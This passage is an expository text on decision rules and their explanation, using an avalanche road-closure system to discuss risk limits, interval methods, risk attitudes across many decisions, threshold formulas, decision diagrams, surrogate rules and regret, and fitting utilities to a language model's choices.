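$$\sum_{j:\,L_{ij}>r}p_{ij}\le s$$

where $L_{ij}$ and $p_{ij}$ are the loss and probability of its outcome $j$, $r$ is the stated size of loss and $s$ is the highest acceptable probability. Danielson calls this a security level and credits the idea to Malmnäs. The sum matters because a designer could otherwise evade the limit by dividing a disaster into several unlikely outcomes. Two kinds of avalanche that each have a probability of 0.8 per cent would both pass a limit of 1.3 per cent, although together they exceed it.

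Suppose the road authority sets the limit at a 1.3 per cent chance of a loss above 200. The table compares the resulting closing thresholds with those of the other policies.

| Policy | 20 vehicles | 100 vehicles | 500 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original losses | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.024 |
| 15.3 per vehicle instead of 5 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Losses replaced by $e^{L/250}-1$ | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.000012 |
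| Avalanche probability weighted as $p^{3/4}$ | 0.059 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Original losses with the limit | 0.12 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The policies below the first row are almost the same at 100 vehicles but differ greatly at 20 and 500, so an explanation of one day's decision can't show which policy the system follows. The limit has the advantage that a duty officer can apply it without understanding exponentials.

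Its main weakness is the cut-off, where a small increase in the loss greatly lowers the probability at which the road closes. With 40 vehicles, an avalanche on the open road causes a loss of exactly 200, so the limit doesn't apply and the road closes above a probability of 0.07. With 41 vehicles, the loss is 205, so the limit applies and the road closes above 0.013.

Ordinary expected-loss thresholds are also sharp, but the two options have equal expected losses there, so a small error in the forecast does little harm. At the risk limit, one option can have a much higher expected loss than the other. With 100 vehicles and a probability of 0.013, leaving the road open has an expected loss of 6.5, against 20 for closing it. A tiny increase in the forecast therefore closes the road and adds 13.5 to the expected loss. This jump violates continuity, as the priority rule for automated vehicles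 did, so no utility function can reproduce the limit.

A limit can also rule out every option. If the authority lowered the stated loss from 200 to 50, closing the road would break the limit whenever there were more than 400 vehicles, because the loss would then certainly exceed 50. Leaving it open would also break the limit if the avalanche probability was above 1.3 per cent. *Catastrophic Risk Evaluation* (Ekenberg, Boman and Linnerooth-Bayer, 1997) discusses this problem and lets the acceptable probability vary with the size of the loss. This makes the cut-offs less abrupt, but the reader then has to learn a schedule of limits instead of two numbers.

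### When the numbers are ranges

Disasters are rare, so there may be too few records to estimate their probabilities and losses precisely. Love Ekenberg and colleagues warn that overprecise figures can be harmful as well as misleading. In the 1990s, Ekenberg, Mats Danielson and Magnus Boman developed a method that accepts ranges instead. The user can say that a probability lies between 3 and 10 per cent, or that one outcome is better than another. A computer turns each statement into an inequality, then considers every set of numbers that satisfies all the inequalities and in which each option's probabilities add up to 1.

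One option is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high for every permitted set of numbers. It is better if its expected utility is also strictly higher for at least one set. An option is admissible if no other option is better. The road system works with losses, so one option is at least as good as another there if its expected loss is never higher.

Suppose that on a day with 100 vehicles the authority's experts can agree only on these ranges:

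| At $p$ between 0.03 and 0.10 | Fixed loss | Extra loss in an avalanche | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave open | 0 | 400 to 600 | 12 to 60 |
| Convoy | 8 | 80 to 120 | 10.4 to 20 |
| Close | 18 to 22 | 0 | 18 to 22 |

The convoy has a lower expected loss than the open road across all the stated ranges, so the system can discard the open road. The totals in the last column don't show this because their ranges overlap. However, both options face the same avalanche probability, whatever it is. The difference between their expected losses is smallest when $p$ is 0.03, the open road's avalanche loss is 400 and the convoy's is 120. Even then, the open road's expected loss is 12 and the convoy's is 11.6.

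The method cannot rank the convoy against closing. The convoy loses 2 more than closing at one extreme and 11.6 less at the other, so both are admissible. Ekenberg and colleagues acknowledge that in most realistic problems the ranges overlap and too many candidates remain.

The next step, which they call contraction, is to shrink every range towards its centre until one option is better throughout. Here the convoy becomes better than closing once the analyst has cut about a quarter of the width from each range. A preference that needs a smaller cut is more robust. Contraction assumes that values near the ends of a range are less reliable than central ones. That is plausible for a vague estimate, but a planner who fears a disaster may be most concerned about the high end of the avalanche forecast, which contraction removes first.

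Another rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. In the example, the highest expected loss is 20 for the convoy and 22 for closing, so this rule also picks the convoy. Ekenberg and colleagues object that such a rule bases the decision on the ends of the ranges, where the estimates are probably least reliable.

Danielson, Ekenberg and Larsson report in *A Second-Order-Based Decision Tool for Evaluating Decisions Under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty* that overlapping results made options hard to distinguish in earlier versions of their software. The new version also uses a distribution of belief over each range. If every value in each of the road's ranges is equally believable, and the values are independent, the probability that the convoy is better than closing is about 99 per cent. This is much more informative than "no ranking", but it depends on the shape of the distributions,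 and experts who could agree only on a range may not agree on a shape.

Ranges make limits stricter because, under the method's basic rule, an option fails if its loss *could* be above the stated size and its probability *could* be above the stated level. If the authority allows at most a 5 per cent chance of a loss above 120, the convoy fails and the system closes the road, because an avalanche might cause a loss of 128 and might have a probability of 10 per cent. If the experts lower their highest estimate of the convoy's extra loss from 120 to 112, the convoy passes. Ekenberg and colleagues give a similar example about a company's protective equipment, in which raising one end of a range by 0.05 reverses the rejection. They recommend checking how stable each rejection is, and a published explanation could include the result: "We rejected the convoy because its loss might exceed 120, but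 a slightly lower estimate would have allowed it."

### One decision or a hundred thousand

Danielson and colleagues argue that an organisation should maximise expected value because it makes many decisions. This suggests the right attitude to risk depends on how many decisions someone is considering together. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, develops this point into what she calls the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent that isn't morally responsible for its own choices acts on behalf of people, but it may be unclear which people. They could be "low-level" agents, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or "high-level" agents, such as the designers and regulators who control thousands of cars.

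Thoma observes that the standard approach to AI design already implies an attitude to risk. If the system's objective really measures value, a system that maximises the objective's average must be risk neutral about value. She argues that risk neutrality is controversial for a single decision. In one of her examples, a rescue centre can send its only team either to an accident where it will certainly save one person or to another where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. The second choice saves 1.5 people on average, but she thinks many people would choose the first after reflection, and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral.

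Suppose a designer has to settle a hundred such cases in advance, with the same choice in each and independent results. The cautious policy saves exactly 100 people. The other saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma thinks it would be unreasonable to insist on the cautious policy here.

The number of cases needed depends on the size of the advantage. Thoma also considers a version in which the chance of saving three people is only 34 per cent, so the riskier choice saves 1.02 people on average. Across a hundred cases, always making that choice would still have nearly an even chance of saving fewer people than the cautious policy. That chance would fall below 0.5 per cent only after more than 33,000 cases, and no rescue centre is likely to face so many.

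The comparison between a sure loss and a gamble changes with the number of decisions. Suppose a system can accept a sure loss of 10 or take a 1 per cent chance of losing 900. The gamble loses 9 on average. Over 100,000 independent decisions, the sure option loses 1,000,000. The gamble loses 900,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 28,300, and has about a 0.02 per cent chance of losing more than the sure option. The middle column of this table gives that chance for smaller numbers of decisions.

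| Independent decisions | Gamble loses more, if the true chance is 1% | Gamble loses more, if the true chance is 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 26% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 78% |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | 99.5% |

As the number of decisions grows, the chance of doing worse rises before it falls, so an operator with a thousand decisions to make can't rely on the argument that works for a hundred thousand. That chance is also a poor measure of risk by itself. It is only 1 per cent for the single gamble in the first row, but a cautious person still rejects that gamble because of how much she might lose.

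The last column shows what happens if the system underestimates the danger. If the true chance is 1.2 per cent in every case, the gamble loses 1,080,000 on average over 100,000 decisions and is almost certain to be worse. In a single decision, this error increases the expected loss by only 1.8. Repetition averages out independent luck but does not correct an error that all the decisions share. Thoma's calculations assume that the probabilities are right and that the cases are independent. Thousands of cars running the same software could easily share an error in their estimates, and a single storm can threaten many roads on the same morning.

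Suppose the designer thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2 per cent. The gamble still loses 900,000 on average, so a risk-neutral designer would take it. But it now has about an even chance of losing more than the certain option, so she can no longer justify it as almost sure to do better. The interval method reveals this problem before anybody commits to a policy. If the chance lies between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent, the gamble's expected loss lies between 7.2 and 10.8, and the method cannot rank it against a certain loss of 10.

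### Whose attitude should count

Thoma gives several reasons for designing artificial agents as proxies for the people who use them. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to accept, and companies and governments could remain neutral by letting each user choose a setting. If there is no setting and the user's preference is unknown, the designer could adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. Users are also closer to the harm than designers. Users of self-driving cars, for example, decide to use the car, may be in it when it crashes, and have to live with the memory. It seems unfair to hold them responsible for a decision that makes sense only across a whole fleet.

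Designers, however, settle thousands of decisions at once. If they make every car cautious, they may adopt a policy that will almost certainly kill more people. In Thoma's example, a car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two. Over 100,000 independent cases, the cautious choice of staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200. Thoma also draws on an argument by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that luck partly determines which cars face such a situation, so responsibility should not fall only on their users. The drawback of the high-level view is that companies or governments gain control over decisions that individuals used to make, and sometimes choose what those individuals would have rejected.

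Some writers deny that the perspective should matter. Thoma attributes to Andreas Wolkenstein the view that a morally reasonable response to a dilemma is the same whether someone considers it alone or as one of many. The economist Paul Samuelson raised the related difficulty of reconciling expected utility theory with refusing a gamble once but accepting a long series of the same gamble. For example, under the road's exponential curve, a 1 per cent chance of losing 900 is equivalent to a certain loss of 76, so a certain loss of 10 is preferable. If a designer applied the same curve to the total over 100,000 independent decisions, the gambles would be equivalent to a certain loss of 7.6 million, and the designer would still choose to lose 1 million for certain. Thoma replies that nobody in her cases is inconsistent, because the user faces one decision and the designer faces the whole series.

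She also says that a risk-averse user would not endorse a risk-neutral policy from above, because in her examples the policy changes neither the outcomes nor the probabilities the user faces. This is less convincing if the user might be one of the victims. Suppose four people are in danger in the rescue example, one at the first accident and three at the second. Someone who doesn't know which of the four they will be has a 25 per cent chance of survival if the team goes to the first accident and a 37.5 per cent chance if it goes to the second. They have a reason to prefer the riskier policy, however cautious they are about their own life.

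Thoma concludes that designers must choose one perspective for each use, and that this creates a problem for the popular idea that designers and users share responsibility. Anyone held responsible can reasonably ask for the decision to be framed from her own point of view, but the designer's and the user's framings can require different designs. A road authority that sets its policy by the total loss across all its roads should therefore say so when it explains a closure. Otherwise a driver may check the calculation for her own road, find that a cautious person would have chosen differently, and assume the system made a mistake.

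## Turning the decision rule into thresholds, rules or diagrams

Once the authority has settled its losses and its attitude to risk, these determine every decision, but a duty officer still needs the decisions in a form she can use before dawn. Sometimes a single threshold or a few questions can reproduce them exactly. Otherwise she has to use a simpler rule that is sometimes wrong, and the authority should find out how much loss the rule's errors cause.

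### The threshold between two options

When a system has two options and one uncertain event, a threshold describes its behaviour completely. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer brought the idea into medicine in 1975, for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without knowing if she has the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation, which starts from four utilities:

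| | Disease (probability $p$) | No disease (probability $1-p$) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | $U_1$ | $U_2$ |
| Do not treat | $U_3$ | $U_4$ |

If the patient is ill, treatment improves the result by $B=U_1-U_3$. If she is healthy, it makes the result worse by $H=U_4-U_2$. Treatment has the higher expected utility when $pB>(1-p)H$, so the threshold is

$$p_t=\frac{H}{H+B}=\frac{1}{1+B/H}$$

$B$ is the loss from leaving a sick patient untreated, and $H$ is the loss from treating a healthy one. The threshold depends only on their ratio. With 100 vehicles on the mountain road, a needless closure has a loss of 20, and leaving the road open in an avalanche has a loss 480 greater than closing it. The ratio $B/H$ is therefore 24, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 24) = 0.04. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria treatment, which doctors may give even when the disease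 is not very probable, with chemotherapy, for which they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis.

Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinicians have not used the model widely, because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones at which doctors act. This gap matters less when the formula is used to explain an automated decision, because a system that applies the formula acts at the calculated threshold, even if a doctor would act at a different one.

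The formula requires the probability and the utilities to be independent of each other. Djulbegovic and colleagues give the example of patients who have had a blood clot and may have another. A new clot is both the disease being diagnosed and the harm that the utilities measure, so the calculation counts it twice. They instead take the underlying condition as certain and calculate a threshold for the risk of the harm. Suppose treatment does harm of 0.02 and prevents 80 per cent of a harm that would otherwise be 0.25. The threshold for the probability of disease is $0.02/(0.8\times0.25)=0.10$, but the threshold for the untreated harm is $0.02/0.8=0.025$. A doctor who applied the 0.10 threshold to a patient's risk of another clot would withhold treatment at a risk of 0.05, where treatment would prevent harm of 0.04 and cause harm of 0.02.

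The road system could make a similar mistake. Suppose half of the avalanches that reach the road hit no vehicles, and the loss of 500 is already an average over hits and misses. If a new forecaster reports the chance that an avalanche hits vehicles (0.03) instead of the chance that one reaches the road (0.06), the system calculates an expected loss of 15 for staying open, when the correct figure is still 30, and leaves the road open. The published threshold of 0.04 would look the same, so an explanation that gives a threshold should also define the event it refers to.

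### Decision diagrams

The forecast usually combines several inputs, and the duty officer may want a rule that starts from those. The four warning signs used earlier have 16 combinations, but with 100 vehicles the officer only needs to check for heavy snowfall, wind and a thaw, without looking for skiers or adding anything up. The road closes if there is heavy snowfall, or if there is wind during a thaw. Otherwise it stays open.

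*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) presents a program that produces such rules automatically for classifiers that calculate the probability of a class from several inputs and answer yes when it reaches a threshold. If the class is "avalanche" and the threshold comes from the formula above, the answers are the road system's decisions. The program branches on each input in a fixed order. Each branch leaves a smaller decision rule for the remaining inputs, and the program merges branches that leave the same rule. The result is an ordered decision diagram that gives exactly the same decisions as the original calculation.

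Merging can make a diagram much smaller. For the rule that closes the road when at least ten of twenty signs are present, only the numbers of signs found present and absent so far matter, so the diagram needs 110 questions to cover all 1,048,576 situations. In a small example from Shih and colleagues, university admission depends on work experience, a first application, an entrance exam and grades. The 16 probabilities reduce to a rule that admits anyone with both work experience and good grades, and anyone who passed the exam on a first application and has either work experience or good grades. Like a diagram, this rule keeps the decision but not how close it was, so it treats applicants with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.997 the same.

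A diagram is useful mainly because a computer can use it to answer questions about the whole rule. Counting the situations that lead to closure takes time proportional to the diagram's size. The computer can also check whether the rule is monotone, meaning that adding a warning sign never reopens a closed road. This check is generally difficult on the original classifier, but on a diagram with yes/no inputs it takes time at most proportional to the square of the diagram's size.

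A threshold for the decision can be more useful than scores for individual inputs. The two-option system closes the road when $n(p-0.02)>2$, where $n$ is the number of vehicles and $p$ is the probability. If $p$ is above 0.02, more traffic moves the decision towards closing, and otherwise the road never closes. Extra traffic can therefore raise or lower the advantage of closing over staying open, but it never reopens the road.

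When the decision also accounts for access to the hospital, greater avalanche danger can lead the system to reopen the road. In the earlier example, closing the road lowered utility by 0.4 if the helicopter was flying and by 0.8 if it was grounded. Suppose strong wind raises the expected avalanche harm from 0.5 to 0.7 and also grounds the helicopter. The system then closes the road in calm weather (0.5 > 0.4) and opens it in the wind (0.7 < 0.8). The official may well approve, since patients would otherwise have no way out, but she should learn about this by checking the system rather than by hearing it from a villager.

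A rule can also fail the monotonicity check harmlessly, because of how its inputs are coded. Shih and colleagues compiled a classifier that guesses the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, with 91.0 per cent accuracy. Its decision rule is not monotone, because a yes-vote favours the Democrats on some issues and the Republicans on others. In this type of classifier, however, a yes-vote on a given issue always favours the same party, so the rule would have been monotone if the researchers had coded every vote so that 1 favoured "Republican". An engineer should code every input so that a higher value means more danger before checking whether a rule is monotone.

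The votes diagram has 630 nodes. Anybody can follow one path through it, which takes at most 16 questions, but few people could predict the classifier's decisions from the whole diagram. The classifier is no shorter when written as rules. Shih and colleagues found 506 minimal combinations of votes that guarantee a decision, and each contains at least nine votes.

Larger problems may be too hard for a computer as well. If the inputs are independent once the class is known, the number of nodes grows at worst in proportion to $b^{n/2}$, where $n$ is now the number of inputs and $b$ the number of values each can take. If hidden variables link the inputs in a tree, Shih and colleagues' bound is $b^{3n/4}$. For 60 yes/no inputs, those expressions equal about a billion and 35 trillion. Compiling even the simpler type of classifier is NP-hard. As with the earlier subset-sum problem, though, the task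 becomes easier if each warning sign adds a whole number of thousandths to $p$. In that case, 60 signs need at most 60,060 nodes.

*Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012), which dates from 2003, uses diagrams to test whether two classifiers always agree and to describe where they differ. An auditor could use the same method to compare the road's diagrams from before and after a change in the loss table. For systems small enough to compile, this shows where two objectives would lead to different behaviour, a question that Shen and colleagues left open.

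A third option takes little extra work if there is only one uncertain event. With 100 vehicles, the convoy runs between the thresholds of 0.02 and 0.12, so one diagram for each threshold describes the whole policy. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) compiles classifiers with more than two classes directly, and faster than earlier methods. The program stops reading inputs once the ones it has read put one class ahead for every possible value of the variables that connect them to the rest. Snowfall has this effect in the example with four signs. The classifiers pick the most probable class, which on the road would nearly always be "no avalanche", but the stopping test would work equally well with expected utilities, because they too are sums over the unknown variables.

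### Short trees and what their errors cost

When the exact rule is too long, an analyst can fit a short one to the system's decisions. She generates many situations, records what the system does in each, and has a program find the small decision tree, called a surrogate tree, that best reproduces the records. A tree that compares one input at a time with a cut-off can only approximate the road's curved boundary, $p=2/n+0.02$ with $n$ vehicles, with a series of steps.

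A fast-and-frugal tree is simpler still, because at least one answer to every question leads straight to a decision. *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions* (Gadzinski and Castello, 2022) gives the example of a lender who refuses anyone who has held their present job for five years or less, refuses anyone else who has ever defaulted, and lends to the rest. The snow, wind and thaw questions also form such a tree, which matches the decision rule exactly. A fast-and-frugal tree is a poor fit for the rule of ten signs. If the signs are independent and each is present half the time, a tree that closes the road whenever one particular sign is present is wrong on 32 per cent of those mornings.

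Gadzinski and Castello applied fast-and-frugal trees to short-term loans in Britain. They fitted a tree, trained groups of neural networks on the variables it had selected, and plotted how those variables affected the networks' predictions. A person then used the plots to reorder the tree's questions or add at most one branch at each. They report a significant gain in accuracy. Their tree predicts whether borrowers repay, so it is an alternative to a lender's existing model. To explain that model, an analyst would have to fit the tree to the model's decisions instead.

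Such programs can choose their questions by weighted accuracy,

$$w\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-w)\times\text{specificity}$$

where sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the tree classifies correctly, specificity is the same share for negative cases, and $w$ sets their relative importance. For the road, a $w$ above 0.5 would make missed closures count for more than needless ones. But every missed closure would still count the same, whether the road carried 20 vehicles or 500.

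Regret measures the expected utility lost by following the simple rule instead of the original one. If $r(x)$ is the option that the rule picks in situation $x$, the average regret is

$$R=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_i EU_i(x)-EU_{r(x)}(x)\Bigr]$$

The rule "close the road if the probability is above 0.04, whatever the traffic" can make errors of very different sizes. With 20 vehicles and a probability of 0.08, the rule closes the road, which has an expected loss of 12, compared with 8 for leaving it open. With 500 vehicles and a probability of 0.03, it leaves the road open, which has an expected loss of 75, compared with 60 for closing it. An agreement score counts each decision as one error, although the first adds 4 to the expected loss and the second adds 15.

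To compare whole rules, suppose that days with 20, 100 and 500 vehicles are equally common, and that the avalanche probability is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The original system then has an average expected loss of 27.6 a day.

| Rule | Agreement with the system | Average regret per day |
|---|---|---|
| Always close | 69% | 3.07 |
| Close above 0.04 | 84% | 1.07 |
| Close above 0.03 | 82% | 0.79 |
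| Under 50 vehicles, close above 0.12; otherwise above 0.04 | 97% | 0.53 |
| Under 50 vehicles, close above 0.12; otherwise above 0.027 | 97% | 0.09 |

Lowering the single threshold from 0.04 to 0.03 makes the rule disagree with the system more often but reduces the regret by a quarter. The last two rules agree with the system equally often, but one has six times the regret of the other, so maximising agreement would not favour the better rule.

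The more useful measure depends on the reader. Agreement matters more to a driver, who wastes her journey if she expects an open road and finds a barrier, even if opening and closing the road were almost equally good. An authority that wants to replace the system with the rule should look at regret, including the worst case. Under "close above 0.04", the worst case is a day with 500 vehicles and a probability just below 0.04, when the rule loses 40. Agreement and average regret also depend on how common each kind of day is. Regret is calculated from the system's own losses, so a rule can have almost no regret and still repeat a serious mistake in the loss table.

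### When one decision leads to another

So far the system has made one decision a day. Suppose that with 100 vehicles it can first send an inspector up the slope, which adds 3 to the loss, and that the inspector can always tell whether an avalanche will come. The system would then close the road only when one is coming, so inspecting has an expected loss of $3+20p$. That is lower than the expected loss from staying open when $p$ is above 0.00625, and lower than the loss from closing without an inspection when $p$ is below 0.85. A small decision tree therefore replaces the threshold of 0.04. The road stays open without an inspection when $p$ is below 0.00625 and closes without one when $p$ is above 0.85. In between, the system sends the inspector and closes the road if she finds that an avalanche is coming.

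An inspection prevents nothing by itself, so an explanation of why the system orders one has to include what the system will do with the result. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues observe in *Rationalization* that there is often no clear guidance on what counts as a good explanation of such decisions. One option is to report that the action had the highest Q-value, which is the expected total reward from taking it and then continuing to act well, but this gives an operator very little information. Another is to describe the whole search through possible futures, which may be too long to read.

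Analysts often draw decision problems as influence diagrams, which show the decisions, the uncertain events, the values and what the decision-maker knows at each point. Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012) explain in *Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits* that a complete strategy needs a choice for every combination of observations. In their example, a woman decides whether to buy a weather report and then whether to take an umbrella. With two possible reports, she has eight strategies, and the circuit they compiled to compare them had 86 nodes and 134 edges.

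If the road system reads one yes/no sensor every hour and remembers all the readings, a three-hour strategy drawn as a tree contains 14 decision points, and there are 16,384 such strategies. A ten-hour strategy has 2,046 decision points, but if only the hour and the latest reading matter, 20 entries are enough to describe it. An analyst should find out how much of the past the policy uses before she tries to draw it. For instance, whether a crew is already on the road may matter as much as the sensor.

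A policy summary shows selected examples instead of the whole tree. One approach, based on the same idea as the critical states mentioned earlier, is to choose the situations where the best option has the largest lead over the worst, because mistakes are most serious there. This works badly for the two-option road. With 500 vehicles and a probability of 0.2, closing is better by 440, while staying open is never better by more than 60. The top examples would therefore all be closures on busy days. An operator who concluded from them that the road always closes would have the agreement and regret in the first row of the table. She would learn more from pairs of similar days on either side of a threshold, such as two days with 500 vehicles and probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03.

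Another approach is to summarise a long sequence of actions by its apparent purpose. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes work that applies intention-aware policy graphs to automated driving, using data from real street scenes. Each node is a type of situation, and each edge carries the probability, estimated from the data, that the vehicle takes a given action and ends up in another situation. The analyst lists possible desires, such as stopping at a stop sign or letting a pedestrian cross. The vehicle's "intention" to fulfil a desire is the probability that it will do so from its present situation, summed over all paths through the graph.

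The same graph gives local and global explanations. If the car brakes when another vehicle cuts in, the local explanation might be that it had a high intention to avoid a collision and that stopping helped fulfil that intention. Across all the recordings, the graph describes how the car generally drives and can reveal undesirable habits, such as ignoring stop signs.

Montese notes that a high intention may reflect either what the vehicle tends to choose or what the surroundings make easy. She is therefore developing a second measure, potential intention, which is the highest intention the vehicle could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. Suppose a car slows for a waiting pedestrian in 80 per cent of cases, and the pedestrian then crosses in 90 per cent of those, but never crosses if the car keeps going. The intention to let the pedestrian cross is 0.72 and the potential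 intention is 0.90, so the car could do more. If both figures were 0.30, the car would already be doing all it could.

The term "intention" overstates what the calculation shows. The analyst chooses the list of desires, and a bus that always ends its route at the depot would be assigned a strong intention to reach it. A single desire also cannot explain why the car gave up a lane change to avoid a collision. Montese is currently working to recover this kind of priority.

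Explanations can also sound right without describing the system. Ehsan and colleagues recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing the video game *Frogger*, and used their remarks to train a network that attaches human-sounding reasons to a program's moves. On three game maps, the network's sentences matched the expected type of remark 69 to 80 per cent of the time, while always giving the most common type matched at most 20 per cent of the time. These figures measure how well the network imitates the players. The researchers acknowledge that such rationalisations need not reflect how the program decided, so an operator should not use them to predict what the program will do.

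### Explaining a choice by a principle

Some systems apply moral constraints before they compare utilities. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a care robot that can either answer a patient's request or recharge. It has enough power to resuscitate the patient in front of it but not to return to the charger afterwards, and other patients will probably need resuscitation later. Maximising expected utility could require the robot to leave. Baum and colleagues think it should stay, partly because people who saw it turn away would stop trusting it.

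Their solution is to filter the robot's options before comparing utilities. If the request is urgent, the robot must answer it. If the request is minor and answering would leave the robot stranded, it must recharge. In all other cases, both options are permitted and the robot takes the one with the higher expected utility. When the filter leaves one option, people can understand the decision and predict the next one without knowing any utilities, from a short explanation: "It stayed because the request was urgent, and urgent requests come first."

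The robot doesn't know which requests are urgent, because its designers withhold this information so that patients cannot exaggerate to get faster service. Baum and colleagues therefore give each principle that supports an option a strength equal to its importance times the probability that it applies. For each option, the robot adds these strengths to the expected utility, and it picks the option with the highest total. Suppose its battery is low and there is a 0.2 chance that a request is urgent, meaning that somebody is dying. If the principle about urgent requests has importance 10 and the one about recharging has importance 4, the strengths are 10 × 0.2 = 2 for answering and 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 for recharging. If the expected utilities are equal, the robot recharges.

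This total is itself an expected utility, with a bonus for each principle that an option satisfies. The robot now sometimes puts urgent requests second, so "urgent requests come first" no longer explains its decisions, and a reader needs the importance numbers to know when it will do so. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes strong guarantees more or less impossible, though they think the robot can still justify each decision. For autonomous weapons and trading systems, they would let the principles override utility completely, even if the system then sometimes has no permitted option.

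A designer can keep a firm constraint under uncertainty by stating it in terms of the forecast, as in the earlier limit of a 1.3 per cent chance of a loss above 200. The system always has an estimate, so it can always apply the limit, and "closed because the chance of a large loss exceeded 1.3 per cent" fully explains any closure the limit forces. However, the limit applies only to the estimated risk and doesn't guarantee that the actual risk on the slope is below 1.3 per cent.

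In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can work out a robot's principle from its explanations. Their program judges a plan by one of three principles. Under deontology, the plan may contain no inherently bad action. Under utilitarianism, it must lead to one of the best states any plan could reach. Under do-no-harm, it may not cause anything bad. The program also states the facts behind its judgement. If a plan contains two inherently bad actions, for instance, either is enough to forbid it under deontology, but the planner has to remove both to make it permissible.

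The researchers recruited 300 people online and kept the 245 who took between 3 and 30 minutes. Each participant read about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a man pulls a lever to divert it, which kills one person instead. The robot judged whether he may pull the lever and gave a reason based on one of the principles. Three of the six versions also covered doing nothing. Participants then predicted the robot's judgement of a new case, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge. They rated how likely the robot was to approve of pushing, of refraining, of both and of neither.

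The principle behind the explanation strongly affected these ratings (F(6, 944) = 33.5, p < 0.0001). People who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing than people who had read either of the other reasons. The comparison with deontology is the most informative because both groups had seen the robot permit pulling the lever, so they must have used its reason to predict what it would approve. Including the alternative made no significant difference.

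This is good evidence that a short reason can teach people something about decisions they haven't seen, but it covers only one new case, in which every outcome was certain. The study had no control group without an explanation, and Krarup and colleagues compared average ratings without reporting how many participants predicted correctly. The deontological explanation was only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, so participants had to assume that pushing a man off a bridge is. Since the designer decides which actions the program counts as bad, a robot with an unusual list could give the same explanation and then act differently in the bridge case from what participants predicted.

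### Building the system from rules

If people need rules to predict a system, its designers could build it from rules from the start. *Ethical autonomous vehicles* (Saarinen, 2024) argues for building cars this way because other road users can then know in advance how a car will decide. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a master's thesis with five interviews and a group discussion. Participants favoured predictability over minimising total harm, but Saarinen notes that earlier research had mostly found the opposite preference. The thesis also leaves out the probabilities of injuries, so participants did not have to say how much extra risk they would accept for a more predictable car.

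In the table of regrets for the road, the two-part rule with thresholds of 0.12 and 0.027 has a regret of 0.09 a day, about 0.3 per cent of the average loss, and a duty officer could learn it in a minute. "Close above 0.03" has a regret of 0.79, nearly nine times as much, but may still be the better rule because the loss table leaves out the benefit of predictability. The rule closes the road on 85 per cent of days. If drivers who can foresee a closure make other plans, and this lowers the loss from each closure by 1, the average loss falls by 0.85 a day, slightly more than the rule's regret.

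A rule with low regret may not keep it if the losses change. If the authority doubles the loss it assigns to an avalanche on the open road from 5 per vehicle to 10, the correct threshold for 20 vehicles falls from 0.12 to 0.06, and the regret of the two-part rule rises from 0.09 to 1.58 a day until somebody recalculates the rule. A system that does the calculation each morning adjusts at once, but the thresholds posted in the duty office are then wrong.

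## Recovering a decision rule from behaviour

So far, the road system has used a loss table that somebody wrote. Suppose the authority instead gives each morning's forecast and traffic count to a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from huge amounts of existing text, and asks whether to close the road. The model contains billions of numbers, but none of them is the loss from an avalanche. An analyst can still ask the model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, look for utilities that would lead to the same choices, and offer those utilities as a global explanation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows this because it concerns only how an agent chooses.

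### A fit by hand

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the analyst has to explain how often it picks each option. A random-utility model supposes that each outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next, and that the language model picks whichever outcome is higher at the time. In the version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the variation follows a bell curve, and the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

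$$\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the average utility of outcome $x$, $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance around it, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Suppose the analyst asks the model 20 times, ten times in each order, whether it prefers a day with the road open or a day with a convoy, with no avalanche in either case. It picks the open road 16 times. In another 20 answers, it picks the convoy over a closed road 14 times. If every variance is 0.5, the square root of the sum of two variances is 1, and the utility gaps can be read from a standard normal table. The rate of 0.8 gives a gap of 0.842 between the open road and the convoy, and the rate of 0.7 gives a gap of 0.524 between the convoy and the closed road. With the closed road set at 0, the convoy has a utility of 0.524 and the open road 1.366.

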